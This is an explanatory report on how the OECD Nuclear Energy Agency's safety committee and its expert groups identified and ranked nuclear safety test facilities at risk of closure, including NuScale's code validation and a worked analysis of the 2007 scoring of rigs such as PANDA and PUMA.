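# How the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency identifies and preserves nuclear safety test facilities at risk of closure

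## Why reactor safety depends on a few large test facilities

The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) is a body of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) through which member countries co-operate on nuclear safety, science and policy. Since the 1990s, its Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations (CSNI) has asked groups of senior experts to list the large experimental facilities that reactor safety research needs, identify those in danger of closing, and recommend international projects to keep them running. These facilities include scaled-down cooling systems, steel vessels that researchers fill with steam and hydrogen, and small research reactors. Researchers need them to study how a power reactor would behave in an accident, because they cannot put a real one through an accident to find out.

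### From an experiment to a safety case

The loss-of-coolant accident has shaped most of this research. A pipe breaks and water escapes from the reactor, much of it as steam. The chain reaction stops, but the fuel keeps producing heat because fission products are still decaying. At first this decay heat is about 5 or 6 per cent of the reactor's full power. If emergency cooling does not replace the lost water, the cladding (the thin metal tubes around the fuel) overheats, reacts with steam and fails.

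Testing this on a real plant is impossible, and building a test rig with the same size, pressure and power is impractical, as Mascari, D'Auria and colleagues (2023) explain in *OECD/NEA/CSNI state-of-the-art report on scaling*. Engineers instead build smaller models and use computer programs, called codes, to apply the results to the full-size plant. A code divides the cooling system into cells and calculates how mass, energy and momentum pass between them over time. Boiling water is too irregular for the basic equations alone, so the code also contains formulas fitted to measurements, such as those for how fast steam and water rush out of a break. To validate a code, analysts use it to simulate an experiment and compare the result with the measurements.

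US regulations require that check. Under the emergency cooling rule in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, an applicant must use an acceptable model to calculate cooling performance for a range of pipe breaks, compare the model with relevant experimental data and identify its uncertainties.

The licensing of NuScale Power's small reactor is a recent American example of this dependence on test facilities. The reactor module has a thermal power of 250 megawatts and sits inside a steel containment vessel in a pool of water. To license it, NuScale had to show the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that the core would stay cool after a pipe break. Its experimental evidence came largely from a test rig at Oregon State University, the NuScale Integral System Test facility, or NIST. According to *Analysis of Blowdown Event in Small Modular Natural Circulation Integral Test Facility*,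 a paper on NuScale's website, the rig has one third of the module's length and 1/253 of its volume, and events in it run at the same speed as in the plant. The module's decay heat is about 12 to 15 megawatts at first, which simple volume scaling reduces to 50 or 60 kilowatts in the rig. Electric heater rods can supply that much heat, so the rig needs no nuclear fuel.

In one pair of tests, NuScale reproduced a break in the pipe that carries water out of the reactor vessel. Heated water circulated through the model as it would in the module. The operators then opened a line to a second vessel, representing the containment, and recorded pressures, water levels, temperatures and flow while the steam condensed. Analysts modeled the rig in NuScale's code, NRELAP5, and used it to calculate the same break. In a staff draft of the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*,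 which the NRC lists under January 2025, the reviewers noted that NuScale described the match between calculated and measured results as "reasonable-to-excellent", and they accepted the tests as support for the code.

The mismatches were more instructive. In a separate condensation test, NRELAP5 overestimated the peak pressure, and NuScale traced the error to how the code handles the film of water on a cold wall when two such walls share one cell. Another discrepancy came from the test rig. In some early comparisons the code underestimated the containment pressure, and NuScale concluded that some heater rods had probably lost part of the powder that fills a 0.005-inch gap inside them. The rods therefore ran hotter and held more heat at the start of a test than the analysts had assumed. With a corrected description of the rods, the code overestimated the pressure by 10 to 12 pounds per square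 inch, an error on the safe side.

NuScale also compared NRELAP5 with measurements that others had made decades earlier. The data on natural circulation came from Semiscale, an American test rig, and the data on flow through breaks came from Marviken, a Swedish nuclear plant that was never fuelled and became an experimental site instead. Agreement was uneven, and in one Semiscale test the code overestimated the flow by up to 40 per cent when the water inventory was low. NRC staff also noticed a significant early difference in another set of old tests, on water boiling away from a bundle of heated rods, but they accepted the modelling because the NuScale design keeps a large amount of water above the core. Validation requires such judgements throughout, because how closely the code must match the experiments depends on how much margin the design has.

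With the code validated, NuScale used it to simulate breaks in several pipes in the module itself. The US limit on cladding temperature is 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,204 degrees Celsius). The water stayed above the top of the core in every calculation, so the cladding never came near that limit. The reviewers accepted the method on the condition that the core stays covered. If a later calculation shows it uncovered, the method no longer applies and NuScale must submit a modified one. The NRC issued the approved version of the method on 16 May 2025, according to its *Topical Reports for the NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval*, and released its *NuScale SDAA Final Safety Evaluation Report* (2025) for the whole design twelve days later. Power Magazine's *NuScale's 77-MWe SMR Clears NRC Review, Sets Stage for First Firm Order* reported that the agency based its approval of the reactor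 on that evaluation.

### What a small model cannot reproduce

A scaled model cannot reproduce everything in the plant accurately. If a cylinder's length is cut to a third and its volume to 1/253, its diameter shrinks about ninefold. Each litre of water then touches roughly nine times as much wall, so the metal absorbs or releases far more heat in proportion than it would in the plant. Designers therefore match the processes that matter most in a given accident and accept distortion in the rest. In NIST, pipes connect the reactor vessel to a separate containment vessel, whereas in the real module the reactor vessel sits inside the containment vessel. For this reason, the NRC staff treated the rig as a test of the code and declined to treat it as a direct test of the reactor's safety.

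Size can also change the physics. Emergency water injected into a reactor vessel has to run down a ring-shaped gap to reach the core, and steam rising through the gap can carry some of it straight out of the break. Mascari and colleagues note that small rigs were a poor guide to this effect, because the flow pattern can change at larger sizes in ways that extrapolation does not reveal. Specialists still disagree about how much distortion from scaling is acceptable. The best available reassurance comes from running similar tests at several scales and checking whether the code is equally accurate on all of them. Mascari and colleagues find that its accuracy may not depend on scale, but the comparison requires access to several working facilities.

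### The kinds of facility

The CSNI's experts use the word "facility" for a semi-permanent installation, generally larger than a laboratory bench, according to the NEA's *Nuclear Safety Research in OECD Countries*, the summary of their 2001 review. They distinguish it from a "capability", the ability to perform a given task, which takes expertise as well as access to the equipment. The main kinds are these:

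- Integral test facilities, such as NIST, model a whole reactor cooling system, usually with electric heaters in place of fuel. Others include PKL in Germany, the Large Scale Test Facility in Japan and ATLAS in Korea.
- Containment vessels let researchers study how steam and hydrogen spread, mix and burn in the building around a reactor. THAI in Germany uses real hydrogen; MISTRA in France uses helium as a stand-in.
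- Molten-core and fission-product rigs reproduce what happens once cooling has failed. Researchers use them to study overheated fuel rods, melt that eats into a concrete floor, or radioactive substances that escape from fuel and travel through pipes.
- Test reactors expose fuel and materials to real neutron radiation, sometimes for years, sometimes in a sudden burst of power that imitates an accident.
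- Zero-power reactors sustain a chain reaction at almost no power. Physicists use them to check codes that calculate how neutrons behave in a core.
- Hot cells are shielded rooms in which technicians handle and examine highly radioactive fuel by remote control.

One kind of test facility cannot replace another. Electric heaters reproduce the heat of a core but not the way uranium fuel swells and cracks after years of irradiation, and a zero-power reactor provides almost no information about boiling.

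### The NEA and its safety committee

The NEA dates from 1958. It had 34 member countries in 2021, according to its *Nuclear Safety Research Support Facilities for Existing and Advanced Reactors* (2021), the most recent of the expert reviews. The members included the United States, France, Japan, Korea and most of western Europe, but not China or India. Part of the agency's mission is to help its members maintain the scientific and technical basis for using nuclear energy safely.

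The CSNI brings together senior safety experts from those countries. It focuses mainly on the safety of existing and new power reactors and other nuclear installations, but also covers human and organisational research (NEA, *Status of Simulation Capability of 3D System-Scale Thermal-Hydraulic (TH) Analysis Codes*, 2024).

Governments and companies own the test facilities, not the agency or the committee. PANDA, a large Swiss installation for studying cooling systems and containments, stands at the Paul Scherrer Institute, a research centre, while PKL belongs to a reactor manufacturer. The NEA's experts said explicitly in 2021 that the CSNI does not intend to act as a host country, which is the country where a facility stands and which bears the main burden of keeping it open. The committee can advise countries and bring them together, but it cannot order anyone to keep a facility open.

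### Why facilities close

Few large test facilities remain partly because earlier research succeeded. From the 1970s to the 1990s, governments paid for extensive research on cooling accidents, and the results helped to confirm that existing reactors were safe. The NEA's experts wrote in 2021 that the need for some of the work diminished after that, as did national funding, and that several large facilities and even whole laboratories closed or cut back. Some of this was reasonable, because a test rig is expensive to keep once the question it was built to study has been answered.

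Test results apply only to particular fuels and reactor designs. American companies now want to leave fuel in reactors for longer and enrich it further. *Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis Evolution* (2026) identifies as a central safety concern the behaviour of such fuel in a loss-of-coolant accident, when it may break into fragments and spill out of its cladding. The Fukushima accident of 2011 also drew attention to the pools where plants store spent fuel. A type of accident that seemed well understood in 1995 can therefore require new experiments, and the test rig may have been scrapped by the time they are needed.

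Lack of money is a separate reason there are so few large facilities. The NEA's experts observed that by 2001 several governments had cut their safety research and were relying more on private companies. They suspected that industry had not made up the difference. Almost nobody was ordering new plants, so manufacturers had turned to servicing and upgrading old ones, and electricity producers faced stiffer competition. A company in that position has little reason to maintain a large rig for research that its current customers are not asking for.

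There is a fair case for making industry pay. The NEA's *Nuclear Safety Research in OECD Countries* (2007) states that companies are responsible for producing enough data to support their own applications, as NuScale did. But the regulator has to be able to question those data, and the 2001 group worried that relying too much on companies would weaken government agencies' ability to do their job.

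Age matters most for test reactors. Many were already old in 2007, and the NEA's experts expected them to reach the end of their lives unless their owners paid for substantial refurbishment. Refurbishment requires one large spending decision rather than a yearly running cost, and a finance ministry can easily refuse it. A government has even less reason to pay if it is turning away from nuclear power or plans no new reactors. National decisions about refurbishment and other matters shut down facilities in Canada, France, Germany and Norway between the 2007 and 2021 reviews.

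### One country pays, many benefit

A problem of incentives underlies these separate causes. The host country pays for a facility's staff, maintenance and eventual demolition, but any country with similar reactors can use the measurements for decades. The Marviken tests took place in Sweden in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and an American company was using them in a licence application some forty years later. A host that weighs the whole cost against only its own benefit may sensibly decide to close a facility whose loss would badly affect other countries. Each of those countries would prefer that another pay to save it.

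Facility owners can limit this benefit, however, by keeping data to themselves. According to the NEA's 2001 summary, an earlier expert group urged the CSNI in 1997 to find a way round persistent difficulties with commercial secrecy and intellectual property. But the power to withhold results also gives other countries a reason to help pay, since contributors can receive data that outsiders do not. The joint projects that the CSNI supports rely on this incentive.

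In 2007, the NEA's experts judged that large, unique test facilities, once lost, were unlikely to be replaced while research budgets stayed tight. A country that waits for its neighbours to pay for a facility may therefore find that it has closed and is hard to replace.

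## What the expert groups listed and what they meant by at risk

Work to save a facility has to begin before it closes, so the CSNI needs to know about closures in advance. The committee gradually took on the task of anticipating closures, after two surveys of research and a catalogue.

### From research surveys to a watch on closures

The CSNI convened its first Senior Group of Experts on Safety Research (SESAR) in 1992. According to the NEA's 2001 summary, the group was to review member countries' current research and judge what they would need next. Its work led to reports in 1994 and 1996, and the group found that countries agreed on research needs in most technical areas. The CSNI was less sure that countries could still do the research, alone or together, because they were losing skilled people and important facilities, and were not replacing the facilities.

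In November 1995 the committee decided to set up another group, SESAR/CAF, to look specifically at capabilities and facilities. In December 1997 the group presented a catalogue with a very large amount of information about what member countries had, although the experts did not claim it was complete. They also urged the CSNI to act as a forum where countries could identify facilities threatened with closure and start international support for them.

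The CSNI recognised that a catalogue recording a single moment was inadequate while the situation kept changing, so in 1997 it created a group with a more urgent mandate, SESAR/FAP. The group had to identify key facilities that might suit international co-operation, whether or not the host country had proposed any. It also had to recommend specific projects and report to the committee every year. For efficiency, the CSNI drew members only from the ten countries with the widest and most advanced research programmes. Thomas King of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission chaired the group, and Russia and the European Commission sent observers.

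The Swiss members worked at the Paul Scherrer Institute, where PANDA is located, and the group ranked PANDA first in priority among rigs used to study the flow of water, steam and heat. This is a conflict of interest, but it is hard to avoid because the people who know that a large rig is about to lose its funding often work at the same site. Outsiders had a chance to object during 2000, when the NEA circulated the final draft to industry, laboratories, government agencies and other expert groups.

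The review, published in 2001, dealt mainly with water-cooled reactors of Western design. The experts went through about 97 technical areas and issues, including cooling, melting fuel, fire, earthquakes and human error. They also looked at some facilities in Russia, because researchers could do useful and sometimes unique experiments at large installations there for an attractive price, and because Western governments wanted to help keep them going. The experts made few recommendations of the highest urgency. For cooling research, they asked the CSNI to consider joint projects at three rigs: PANDA, PKL and SPES (an Italian model of a reactor cooling system).

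### The updates of 2007 and 2021

In December 2002 the CSNI approved a follow-up, SESAR/SFEAR, to assess the need for key facilities and a strategy for maintaining them. According to the NEA's 2007 report, the experts extended the work to Russian-designed reactors, advanced water-cooled reactors and high-temperature gas-cooled reactors. They left out spent fuel storage and any design more than ten years from deployment.

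The experts made recommendations only in five areas that belong almost entirely to the nuclear industry: cooling, fuel, reactor physics, severe accidents (those in which the core is badly damaged), and the integrity of equipment and structures. They described earthquake and fire research facilities but recommended no action on them, because other industries also need that research and might help pay for it. The participants gave their personal views, which did not bind their employers or governments.

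The CSNI commissioned the most recent review, SESAR/SFEAR2, in June 2017. Joanne Ball of Canada chaired a group of 18 experts from 14 countries, and the NEA published their report in 2021. After Fukushima, the group added spent fuel pools to its scope. It also added cybersecurity and hazards such as flooding, and discussed sodium-cooled, molten-salt and small modular reactors in general terms.

The mandate required the experts to consider facilities in every NEA country and, as far as possible, in China and India. According to the NEA's 2021 report, India had built a rig similar to RD-14M, a Canadian facility that modelled a heavy-water reactor's cooling system and closed in 2019, but the experts did not know whether the Indian rig was operating. A facility that seems unique within the NEA may therefore have a working equivalent elsewhere.

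### Facilities and capabilities

The 2001 group's term "facility" could also cover analytical equipment specially built for one type of study. Its term "capability" required expertise and access to equipment. A country can have a capability without owning the equipment if its specialists can use a rig abroad, and it can lose the capability when the people who know how to run its rig retire, even if it still has the rig. The 2021 experts described a capability that partly survived the loss of its facilities. Canada had closed its large installations for burning hydrogen, but THAI in Germany could do some of the same work. THAI could not show how a hydrogen flame accelerates into a detonation, and the experts wrote that any country needing that research would have to find another facility.

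In 2001 the experts concluded that member countries already had most of the machines and hot cells they needed to test ageing reactor materials. The results, however, were spread across different organisations and countries, in incompatible formats. The group therefore proposed a shared data bank and a centre of excellence, meaning an expert team that several countries support, and saw no need to single out laboratories for joint operation.

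### What "at risk" means

For each facility in the 2007 review, the experts recorded a planned duration of operation by answering the question "When may the facility likely be shut down without CSNI action?" A facility was in short-term danger if the answer fell within the next one or two years. "At risk" is therefore a forecast that a facility will close within a fixed period if the CSNI does nothing. The forecast rests on expert judgement, and the reviewers attached no probability to it. The experts scored importance separately, so a facility can be at risk without being worth saving.

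The period used to define "at risk" changed slightly between reviews. In 2001 the experts defined "short term" as under five years for research planning, but they singled out PANDA, PKL and SPES because those rigs might close within one or two years. The 2007 group kept the one-to-two-year window, and the 2021 group extended it to three years.

| Review | Commissioned | Window for short-term risk | Minimum size |
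|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1997 | 1–2 years for the cooling rigs | $1 million |
| 2007 | December 2002 | 1–2 years, up to the end of 2007 | Over $1 million a year to run, or over $2 million to replace |
| 2021 | June 2017 | 1–3 years | Over EUR 5 million to replace, or EUR 2 million for very unusual facilities |

A facility can be at risk even if nobody has announced plans to close it. In the 2021 review, the risk often arose because a research contract was ending. PANDA's joint project was due to finish in 2021 and PKL's in 2020. The operators of both rigs expected to propose new projects, but neither had secured funding. PANDA had been in the same position in 2001 and 2007.

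PANDA kept operating through twenty years of being considered at risk, so it is fair to question what the warning is worth. New joint projects arrived each time, and nobody can know what would have happened to PANDA without them. The forecast is easier to check where the CSNI did not step in. It was too pessimistic for at least two facilities, the American cooling rigs APEX and PUMA, which were on the 2007 risk list but still operating in 2021. The later group attributed their survival to strong support from industry.

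A single review could also be unclear about which facilities were at risk. One table in the 2007 report describes PKL as "active and not in near-term danger", while another lists it among the facilities that might close by the end of that year.

The experts put facilities they considered critical but not in immediate danger on a separate list for long-term monitoring. The 2007 version lists 29 facilities, arranged by reactor type and technical area. Six of them were also on the risk list, and for four of those six the experts noted that they assumed someone would first act to preserve the facility. A typical case from 2021 is TROI, a Korean facility for studying what happens when molten reactor core meets water. It is one of the few that can use up to 20 kilograms of real core material. No one planned to dismantle it, but it had stood unused for several years, so the experts asked the CSNI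 to monitor it.

Monitoring a facility involves no deadline and no funding. The Halden test reactor in Norway was on the monitoring list in 2007, but it never appeared on a risk list before it closed in 2018.

### Size thresholds

The reviewers set a minimum size because the CSNI can organise only a few joint projects, and a small rig does not need funding from several governments. In 2001 the cut-off was "US$1 million or more", but it is unclear from the summary whether this was a yearly cost or the cost of a whole project. In the 2007 review, a facility qualified for study if it cost more than $1 million a year to run or more than $2 million to replace.

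The 2007 experts also considered a facility for CSNI action only if it ranked highly for its technical area and would cost at least $2 million to replace. A rig that was expensive to run but cheap to rebuild could therefore be reviewed but not recommended for action. This rule is sensible if the aim is to protect investments that nobody will make again, but it gives less protection to a skilled team whose equipment is cheap.

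By 2021 the main threshold had risen to a replacement cost of EUR 5 million, a bigger increase than inflation can explain. The experts still considered running costs but no longer set a figure for them. They allowed a lower threshold of EUR 2 million for very unusual facilities, and they advised the CSNI to keep monitoring smaller unique facilities as it turned its attention to test reactors.

Hot cells are essential to fuel research, but there are so many that the 2007 group thought it impractical for the CSNI to follow them all. The group left each country to monitor its own hot cells and report any worrying losses.

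### A register, a risk list and a recommendation

A register lists existing facilities, while a risk list includes only those that may soon close. Experts do not necessarily recommend action on every facility at risk. In the 2007 review, they found 12 facilities in short-term danger and concluded that four should be preserved: PANDA, MISTRA, the French test reactor PHEBUS and the German rig QUENCH, which overheats fuel rods. They asked the CSNI to organise joint projects at only two, PANDA and MISTRA.

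The experts had a different reason for each omission. PHEBUS was so expensive, and its experiments took so long to prepare, that the experts left the French authorities to propose a programme. Researchers had already done a great deal of work at QUENCH, so the experts wanted Germany to show that further tests would produce useful new information. PKL was in danger too, but researchers could study the same type of reactor at Japan's Large Scale Test Facility, which seemed secure. The group chose PANDA over PUMA because it considered one large cooling rig for boiling-water reactors essential, and PANDA was the bigger and more versatile of the two.

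The 2021 review's main table of facilities "in danger" lists 16, but eight of them had already closed. The experts included those eight to show what had happened to facilities on the 2007 lists.

Another NEA committee, the Nuclear Science Committee, attempted a full register. In 2005 it formed an expert group to identify the facilities nuclear science and technology would need, and Japan's science ministry helped to pay for the study. The group built the Research and Test Facilities Database. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Research and Test Facilities Required in Nuclear Science and Technology* (2009), the group's members started with a spreadsheet and filled it from their own contacts, the websites of research institutes, the databases of other international bodies and earlier NEA reports, including the 2007 review. The database had more than 700 entries, including particle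 accelerators and chemistry laboratories as well as reactors and cooling rigs. Users could search it by country, type of facility, application or owner.

The NEA released the database to member countries on 20 July 2007, as *Nuclear Facilities in OECD Countries* (2011) reports, and to the public early in 2008. When public access began, the agency had a recorded check for only about 80 per cent of the facilities, although the same paper gives the impression that facility owners had checked every record. For the rest, users saw little more than a name, a country, some links and a notice that nobody had yet checked the record.

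Even a complete and accurate register would not show whether there are enough facilities. The expert group made this point about nuclear data, the measurements of how atomic nuclei react with neutrons and other particles. The database lists many machines that can make such measurements, but far fewer are accurate enough for current needs or can handle radioactive samples, and many of them spend only a small part of their operating time on this work.

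Keeping the database up to date proved difficult. Poplavskaia (2017), in *RTFDB & Possible links with NI-2050*, told an NEA advisory panel that it had grown to 1,262 entries. Interns had done much of the upkeep, coming from a Korean university in 2013 and 2015 and a Russian one in 2017. The 2017 revision added 332 entries and updated 345. But the search function could not handle more than 1,000 entries, the software had no manual, and the data had no backup. Poplavskaia called for a new design and planned to draft a specification for a successor. It is unclear whether the NEA built one or has kept the original current, so an entry is not good evidence that a facility is operating today.

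A register may be easier to maintain when researchers use it to find a place to work. SNETP (2024), a European association for nuclear research, set out to update and consolidate its own database of user facilities under OFFERR, an EU-funded project that helps researchers gain access to nuclear laboratories. That funding is also temporary, since the project runs from 2022 to 2026.

### How old the lists were on publication

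Each review took about four years or more from commission to publication, longer than the period in which its at-risk facilities might close. The 2001 group made only a few updates to its text after December 1999. A cooling rig at risk of closing within one or two years of that date could therefore have closed before the report was published.

Some closures came even sooner. The experts removed BETHSY, a French cooling rig, from their original list because it was no longer available. While still writing, they learned of the upcoming closure of FARO, a European Commission facility in Italy for studying contact between molten fuel and water. They considered FARO unique and recommended that specialists meet to consider what to do without it.

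The same problem is more obvious in the 2007 report. Its short-term window covered 2006 and 2007, so it ended the year the report was published.

The 2021 report's table of facilities in danger covers 2019 to 2021, but its executive summary gives the period as 2021 to 2024. According to the summary, Japan will probably propose a new joint project at its Large Scale Test Facility, but according to the main text, Japan had not decided whether to keep supporting the facility at all. The summary also describes a French project called ESTER as under way, while a later chapter describes it as still in preparation. The most likely explanation is that the experts wrote most of the text around 2019 and someone revised the summary shortly before publication. The summary is therefore likely to be the better guide to a particular facility's status in 2021.

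The delay probably mattered less to the CSNI than to governments and companies that relied on the published report. The 2001 group reported to the committee every year, and the CSNI approved the specialist meeting before the report came out. One meeting, on the behaviour of core debris, had already taken place by the time the experts finished the text.

The reviews were too far apart to catch every facility at risk. Six years passed between the first two reports on facilities at risk and fourteen between the second and third, but the experts looked no more than three years ahead for immediate dangers. A facility that was secure in 2007 could lose its funding in 2010 and close in 2012 without appearing on a risk list. The 2001 group had described its work as a "rolling programme" and expected a new CSNI review group to continue it. Between reports, a facility's protection from closure depended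 on how closely the committee and its working groups followed the monitoring list.

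## How the reviews decided which facilities were essential

The CSNI can support only a few joint projects at a time, so the expert groups had to decide which threatened facilities mattered most. The 2001 group used a set of questions. The 2007 group added a numerical score, which the 2021 group dropped. The score reflected what the 2007 group valued, but the experts sometimes departed from it to account for factors it left out.

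### The questions of 2001

The 2001 group used the same template for every issue. It rated the issue's safety significance as high, medium or low, then recorded whether researchers already knew enough to resolve it and, if not, whether resolving it required a facility or research programme. According to the NEA's 2001 summary, the overriding criteria for any recommendation were that the issue was a major one in the short term and that the facility was under threat.

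The reviews used further criteria to narrow the choice. A facility needed a clear owner, ideally one that would support an international programme there, and it had to be flexible enough for different users. Its research also had to be unique to the nuclear industry, which included experiments on melting cores but excluded general work on heat transfer. Later groups also used "unique" to describe a facility that can do experiments no other facility can do.

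The template shows why an issue deserved attention, but it doesn't help much in choosing between two facilities that both meet its criteria. The group ranked the three threatened cooling rigs in the order PANDA, PKL, SPES and described what each could do, but the summary doesn't show how far apart they were.

### Three ratings and a sum

The 2007 group began by listing the open safety issues in each technical area, including 14 in cooling and 18 in severe accidents. The experts rated each issue for its safety relevance and for the state of knowledge about it. They then rated each suitable facility for its importance to resolving that issue. The NEA's 2007 report defines the ratings and gives them these point values:

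| Rating | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety relevance of the issue | 1.0: directly affects critical safety functions such as removing decay heat, key assumptions in the safety analysis, or the scope of a possible new issue | 0.6: concerns uncertainty about a known issue | 0.3: unrelated to critical safety functions |
| State of knowledge | 0.3: existing research programmes provide enough information to resolve the issue | 0.6: more information would help, but regulators can resolve the issue conservatively without it | 1.0: researchers need more information to understand the issue |
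| Importance of the facility | 1.0: can contribute directly to resolving the issue | 0.6: can help reduce uncertainty | 0.3: researchers can get the information in other ways |

The points for knowledge run in the opposite direction from the others, because an experiment is worth more when researchers know less. For each issue the experts multiplied the three numbers, and they then added up the results for all the issues in one technical area:

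Facility score = sum over issues of (safety relevance × state of knowledge × facility importance)

A single issue can therefore add between 0.027 and 1.0 to a facility's score. The behaviour of fuel in a loss-of-coolant accident was worth the maximum, because the experts considered it highly relevant and poorly understood. The French test reactor PHEBUS could test fuel under those conditions, so it earned a full point from that issue. In cooling research, no issue was both highly relevant and poorly understood, so a rig could earn at most 0.6 from any one issue.

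The experts warned readers not to compare scores from different technical areas. A facility's total score depends partly on how many issues the group listed in its area, so a severe-accident facility that scored 1.2 is not necessarily less important than a cooling rig that scored 1.9.

### PANDA and PUMA worked out

PANDA in Switzerland and PUMA at Purdue University in the United States were the two large rigs that could model the cooling of a boiling-water reactor, in which water turns to steam in the core. PANDA is full height and has very large connected vessels. PUMA is a quarter-scale model.

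The experts rated the two rigs on six issues in total. One was passive safety systems, which cool a reactor without pumps, by means such as gravity and natural convection. Another was power oscillations, which can arise in a boiling-water reactor because steam bubbles affect the chain reaction, which in turn affects how much water boils. The third was two-phase natural circulation, in which water and steam move because their densities differ. The next two were thermal stratification, in which hot fluid settles above cold, and thermal cycling, the repeated heating and cooling of metal where streams at different temperatures meet. The sixth was accidents that begin while a reactor is shut down.

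| Issue | Safety relevance | State of knowledge | PANDA | PUMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive safety systems | High (1.0) | Medium (0.6) | High: 0.60 | Medium: 0.36 |
| Stability and power oscillations | High (1.0) | Medium (0.6) | Not rated | Medium: 0.36 |
| Two-phase natural circulation | High (1.0) | Medium (0.6) | Medium: 0.36 | Medium: 0.36 |
| Thermal stratification | Low (0.3) | Medium (0.6) | High: 0.18 | Medium: 0.11 |
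| Thermal cycling | Low (0.3) | Medium (0.6) | Medium: 0.11 | Not rated |
| Accidents during shutdown | High (1.0) | Medium (0.6) | High: 0.60 | Medium: 0.36 |
| Total | | | 1.85 | 1.55 |

For passive safety systems, PANDA scores 1.0 × 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.60 and PUMA scores 1.0 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. PANDA's total is 0.60 + 0.36 + 0.18 + 0.11 + 0.60 = 1.85, which the NEA published as 1.9. PUMA's total is 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.11 + 0.36 = 1.55, published as 1.6.

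The experts seem to have rounded each product to two decimal places before adding. The exact totals, 1.848 and 1.548, would round to 1.8 and 1.5. Rounding each product first reproduces the published scores of all 13 cooling facilities, but not that of NSRR, a Japanese test reactor that exposes fuel to short bursts of power. NSRR's ratings give a score of about 1.4, but its published score is 0.7. The discrepancy probably did no harm, because NSRR was not in danger and the experts put it on their monitoring list anyway.

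### How far one rating moves a score

One different rating would have removed PANDA's lead over PUMA. If the experts had rated PANDA "medium" for passive safety systems, that issue would have contributed 0.36 to a total of 1.61. Both rigs would then have had a published score of 1.6.

Changing an issue's rating changes the score of every facility that can study it. If the experts had rated thermal stratification as highly relevant, PANDA's score would have risen by 0.42 and PUMA's by 0.25.

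The order of the two rigs also depends on the point values, which the experts listed without explaining how they chose them. The state of knowledge does not affect the order because it is "medium" for all six issues. The value of a "medium" facility rating matters more because PUMA received no other rating. With the other values unchanged, PUMA would have overtaken PANDA if that rating had been worth more than about 0.77.

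PANDA's score for severe accidents depends on a less certain rating. The experts rated PANDA "medium" on containment integrity for current reactors and "high" for advanced reactors with passive systems. The published total of 1.0 requires the higher rating. PANDA would have scored 0.7 with the lower one, the same as the French containment vessel MISTRA.

The state-of-knowledge rating is also partly circular. A "high" rating means that existing research programmes provide enough information, and it lowers the score of every facility used to study the issue. But some of those programmes may depend on the facilities that are about to close. For example, researchers used the German rig QUENCH to study the conditions that lead to a core melt and ways of cooling an overheated core. The experts rated knowledge of both issues as "high", so QUENCH earned only 0.30 from each and 0.96 in total. If they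 had rated the knowledge as "medium" because QUENCH might close, its total would have been 1.56. The group also warned that most facilities for studying these two issues were in short-term danger.

### Versatility, uniqueness and cost

Adding scores across issues favours a facility that can study many issues fairly well over one that is the only option for a single issue. APEX, an American cooling rig, scored 1.6, even though it was rated "medium" on five of its six issues and other rigs could also study each of the six. MTF, a Canadian rig, scored 0.2, although it was the only facility the experts listed for studying the heavy water that surrounds the fuel channels in Canadian reactors. They rated it "high" for that issue, but the issue was of medium relevance and researchers already understood it well.

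The score therefore reflects uniqueness only slightly. A facility loses points if researchers can get the same information in other ways, but it gets no extra points for being the only one of its kind.

Versatility is valuable because nobody knows which safety question will come up next, and a flexible rig is more likely to be useful for it. In 2007 the experts defined a versatile facility as one likely to be useful for other issues or future plants after reasonable modifications. They assigned no points to versatility, but they considered it when they drew up their recommendations.

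A facility's total score also depends on how the experts divided the subject into issues. PKL, the German cooling rig, models a pressurised-water reactor, in which high pressure keeps the water in the core from boiling. It earned about 0.6 of its 2.9 points from three issues that the experts did not apply to current boiling-water reactors, so PANDA could not earn those points. One of these issues was the risk that water containing too little boron, which absorbs neutrons, could enter the core and restart the chain reaction. The experts cautioned against comparisons between technical areas, but comparing rigs for different reactor types within one area has a similar problem.

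The formula also leaves out cost. The experts applied the $2 million minimum for replacement cost separately, and classed costs up to $10 million as "medium" and anything above that as "high". But replacement cost does not show whether a facility is good value to keep. PUMA may have offered more points per dollar than PANDA, since it cost less than $1 million a year to run and PANDA cost between $1 million and $2 million, but the experts did not calculate this.

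### From a score to a recommendation

The 2007 group said it would consider only facilities with high scores, but it set no minimum. The 12 facilities in short-term danger fared as follows, according to the NEA's 2007 report:

| Facility | Score | Replacement cost | Recommended short-term action |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKL | 2.9 (cooling) | High | None |
| PANDA | 1.9 (cooling), 1.0 (severe accidents) | High | CSNI joint project |
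| APEX | 1.6 (cooling) | High | None |
| PUMA | 1.6 (cooling) | Medium | None |
| PHEBUS | 2.3 (severe accidents), 1.0 (fuel) | High | France to propose a programme |
| VULCANO | 1.2 (severe accidents) | High | None |
| QUENCH | 1.0 (severe accidents) | Medium | Germany to propose a programme |
| MISTRA | 0.7 (severe accidents) | High | CSNI joint project |
| CTF, LSVCTF, ARTIST | 0.6 each (severe accidents) | Medium | None |
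| COMET | 0.4 (severe accidents) | Medium | None |

PKL had the highest cooling score of any threatened facility but received no recommendation, because the experts counted on other rigs, such as Japan's Large Scale Test Facility (LSTF, also called ROSA), to cover its reactor type. PKL and LSTF both totalled 2.86 before the final rounding. LSTF operates at full pressure, and the experts rated it higher for passive safety systems. They rated PKL higher for natural circulation, and its four identical cooling loops let researchers study what happens when the loops behave differently.

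The 2001 group had argued against relying on a substitute in another country. Its cooling specialists wrote that every major rig had at least one important feature that no other rig could replace, and that countries could not count on key facilities elsewhere staying open. By 2021, PKL and LSTF were both on the risk list. But PKL may have been at less risk of closure in 2007 than its place on that year's list suggests, because the 2007 report also mentions a new project that was continuing PKL's experiments.

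The boiling-water rigs PANDA and PUMA were both threatened, so neither had a secure substitute. The experts chose PANDA, citing its replacement cost, size and versatility, but not its slightly higher cooling score. They did not discuss the disadvantage of losing PUMA, which could simulate how steam and the chain reaction interact to produce power oscillations, an issue on which PANDA had no rating. Without PUMA, researchers studying these oscillations would have had to rely on THYNC, a smaller Japanese rig with the same "medium" rating as PUMA.

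The experts recommended a joint project at MISTRA rather than at VULCANO, a French facility for studying how molten core material breaks down concrete, and gave no reason. This is the hardest of their choices to explain, because VULCANO scored 1.2, behind only PHEBUS and THAI for severe accidents, while MISTRA tied for eighth among 28 facilities.
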